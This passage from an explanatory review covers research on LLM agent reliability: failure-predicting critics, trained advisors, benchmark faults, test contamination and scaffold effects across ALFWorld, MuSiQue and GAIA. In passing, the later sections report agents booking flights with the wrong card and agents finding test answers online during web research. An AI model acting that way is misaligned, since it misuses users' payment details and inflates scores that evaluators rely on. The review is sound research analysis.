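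These estimates of r and d are uncertain. An agent that solves about 11% of 50 games has only five or six successes per run, so the value of d rests on very few games. Some of the changes would also have happened without the critic, because an inconsistent agent's second run turns some failures into successes and some successes into failures by chance. To measure the critic's effect, researchers would need to compare it with an ordinary second run.

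A correct warning can still do harm. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of finishing from its present position. The critic is right to predict that it will probably fail, but its warning doesn't identify the problem. If the warning leads the agent to abandon a sound plan, the chance of success may fall to 20%. Warnings can also be mistaken. On HotpotQA, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give the right answer. The agent would drop the answer and start an unnecessary search, which set off further interventions. Qwen3-8B succeeded 49% of the time when it was warned at random, as often as the critic had warned it. This was only slightly below its 51% success rate with the critic in the same test.

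Vasudev and colleagues also calculated how well a perfect critic would do. If it had intervened only in HotpotQA runs that would otherwise have failed, Qwen3-8B would have reached 64.7%. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result (pass@2) would have given 68.0%. Choosing between finished attempts can't disrupt either of them, but outside a test someone must recognise the better one.

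The advisor that Polezhaev and colleagues trained had much better results. It writes a short analysis and suggests what to do next, rather than predicting failure. The agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per episode. During training, the advisor wrote several pieces of advice at the same point in an episode, the agent continued from each one, and the advice that led to success earned a reward. The advisor roughly doubled Qwen3-4B's success rate in both ALFWorld and MuSiQue, with no change to the agent itself.

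Training the advisor seems to have been essential. With an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B as its advisor, the agent scored 20.2% on ALFWorld, compared with 23.8% alone. Kimi K3, a much stronger model, scored 38.6% on MuSiQue alone, 30.2% with an untrained copy of itself as advisor, and 51.0% with the small trained advisor. The timing of the advice also mattered. When Qwen3-4B received the trained advisor's advice at a fixed step in each MuSiQue episode, it scored 30.9% with advice at step 4 but 17.8% with advice at step 3, which was worse than with no advice.

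The minimum of three searches per MuSiQue question makes some of these gains hard to interpret. Polezhaev and colleagues applied it to every run on the 20 supplied paragraphs, but on Wikipedia they appear to have applied it only to the agents without a trained advisor. The Wikipedia gain for Qwen3-4B, from 10.4% to 21.1%, may therefore be partly due to the rule. The ALFWorld comparison between trained and untrained advisors is easier to interpret because both used the same instructions.

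### From puzzles and games to real work

The best argument for using Sokoban to study reliability is that an agent marked as failing has certainly failed. When researchers removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, agents' accuracy rose and they also appeared better calibrated, because an agent that is right but marked wrong looks overconfident. About 9% of MuSiQue questions may have similar faults. In Sokoban, researchers can also make a puzzle longer without changing its rules, restore any position exactly, and easily repeat an episode thousands of times. Some mistakes in Sokoban cannot be repaired by any later move. Deleting the wrong file is the same kind of mistake, but its consequences are too serious for researchers to repeat the experiment freely.

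But a Sokoban agent sees the whole board and knows exactly what each push will do. Agents in ordinary software often don't have that information, and they may be able to stop and ask someone before doing something irreversible. A low deadlock rate therefore shows that an agent can foresee the effects of its actions when it knows all the rules, but not that it will notice when it doesn't know them.

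The small set of actions in these tests may also hide a lack of robustness. Rabanser and colleagues found that most leading models handled reworded instructions well on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of tool calls are valid. On GAIA, where agents can search for information in many ways, similar rewording sharply lowered the accuracy of several models. ALFWorld is closer to τ-bench in this respect, especially when the program lists the valid commands, so an agent that copes with rewording there could still be sensitive to it in more open-ended work.

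None of the three tests penalises careless behaviour along the way. An ALFWorld agent that opens every drawer in the house loses only steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) points out that web tests have the same weakness, since an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero. In the paper's airline tests, some agents booked flights with the wrong card. A training method that rewards only the final result gives an agent no reason to avoid such actions.

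Public test data is another problem. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents doing web research tasks came across the test's answers online. A MuSiQue agent with access to the open web could do the same, and its model may also remember answers from training. Newly generated Sokoban boards avoid this problem, although a model can still become skilled at a particular generator's puzzles.

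Scores also depend on the *scaffold*, the set of prompts, tools and control programs around the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds made for one test were more accurate than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a programming test. One published scaffold for τ-bench included tasks from the test among its examples. In ALFWorld, the prompt that Polezhaev and colleagues gave their advised agents included a short recipe for each of the six types of chore, which is help that a user could not give an agent for an unfamiliar job.

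The most direct way to find out whether these scores predict performance on real tasks is to test the same models on both. The available comparisons are small and their results are not fully consistent. Vasudev and colleagues' three models ranked in the same order on ALFWorld and GAIA, with MiniMax-M2.1 first and Qwen3-8B last. With only three models, that would happen by chance one time in six. Polezhaev and colleagues tested two models on MuSiQue and on three more realistic sets of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B beat Qwen3-4B on all of them, but its lead varied greatly: 16 points on MuSiQue with Wikipedia, 22 on a harder web research test, 6 in retail customer service and 43 in airline customer service.

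A model trained on a test can outscore another model there but do worse than it on other tasks. Zhu and colleagues' small trained models far outscored GPT-5.6-Luna on ALFWorld but fell far behind it on AppWorld. An ALFWorld score is therefore a more plausible guide to a model's performance on other tasks if the model wasn't trained on ALFWorld.

Reliability may carry over even less well than accuracy. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of Rabanser and colleagues' results, reports that an agent can be reliable on open-ended reasoning and struggle with structured customer service, or the reverse. The critic's effect on MiniMax-M2.1 is a clear example. It lowered the model's score on GAIA by at least 30 points, but would have seemed harmless in tests on ALFWorld alone, where the score changed by half a point at best.
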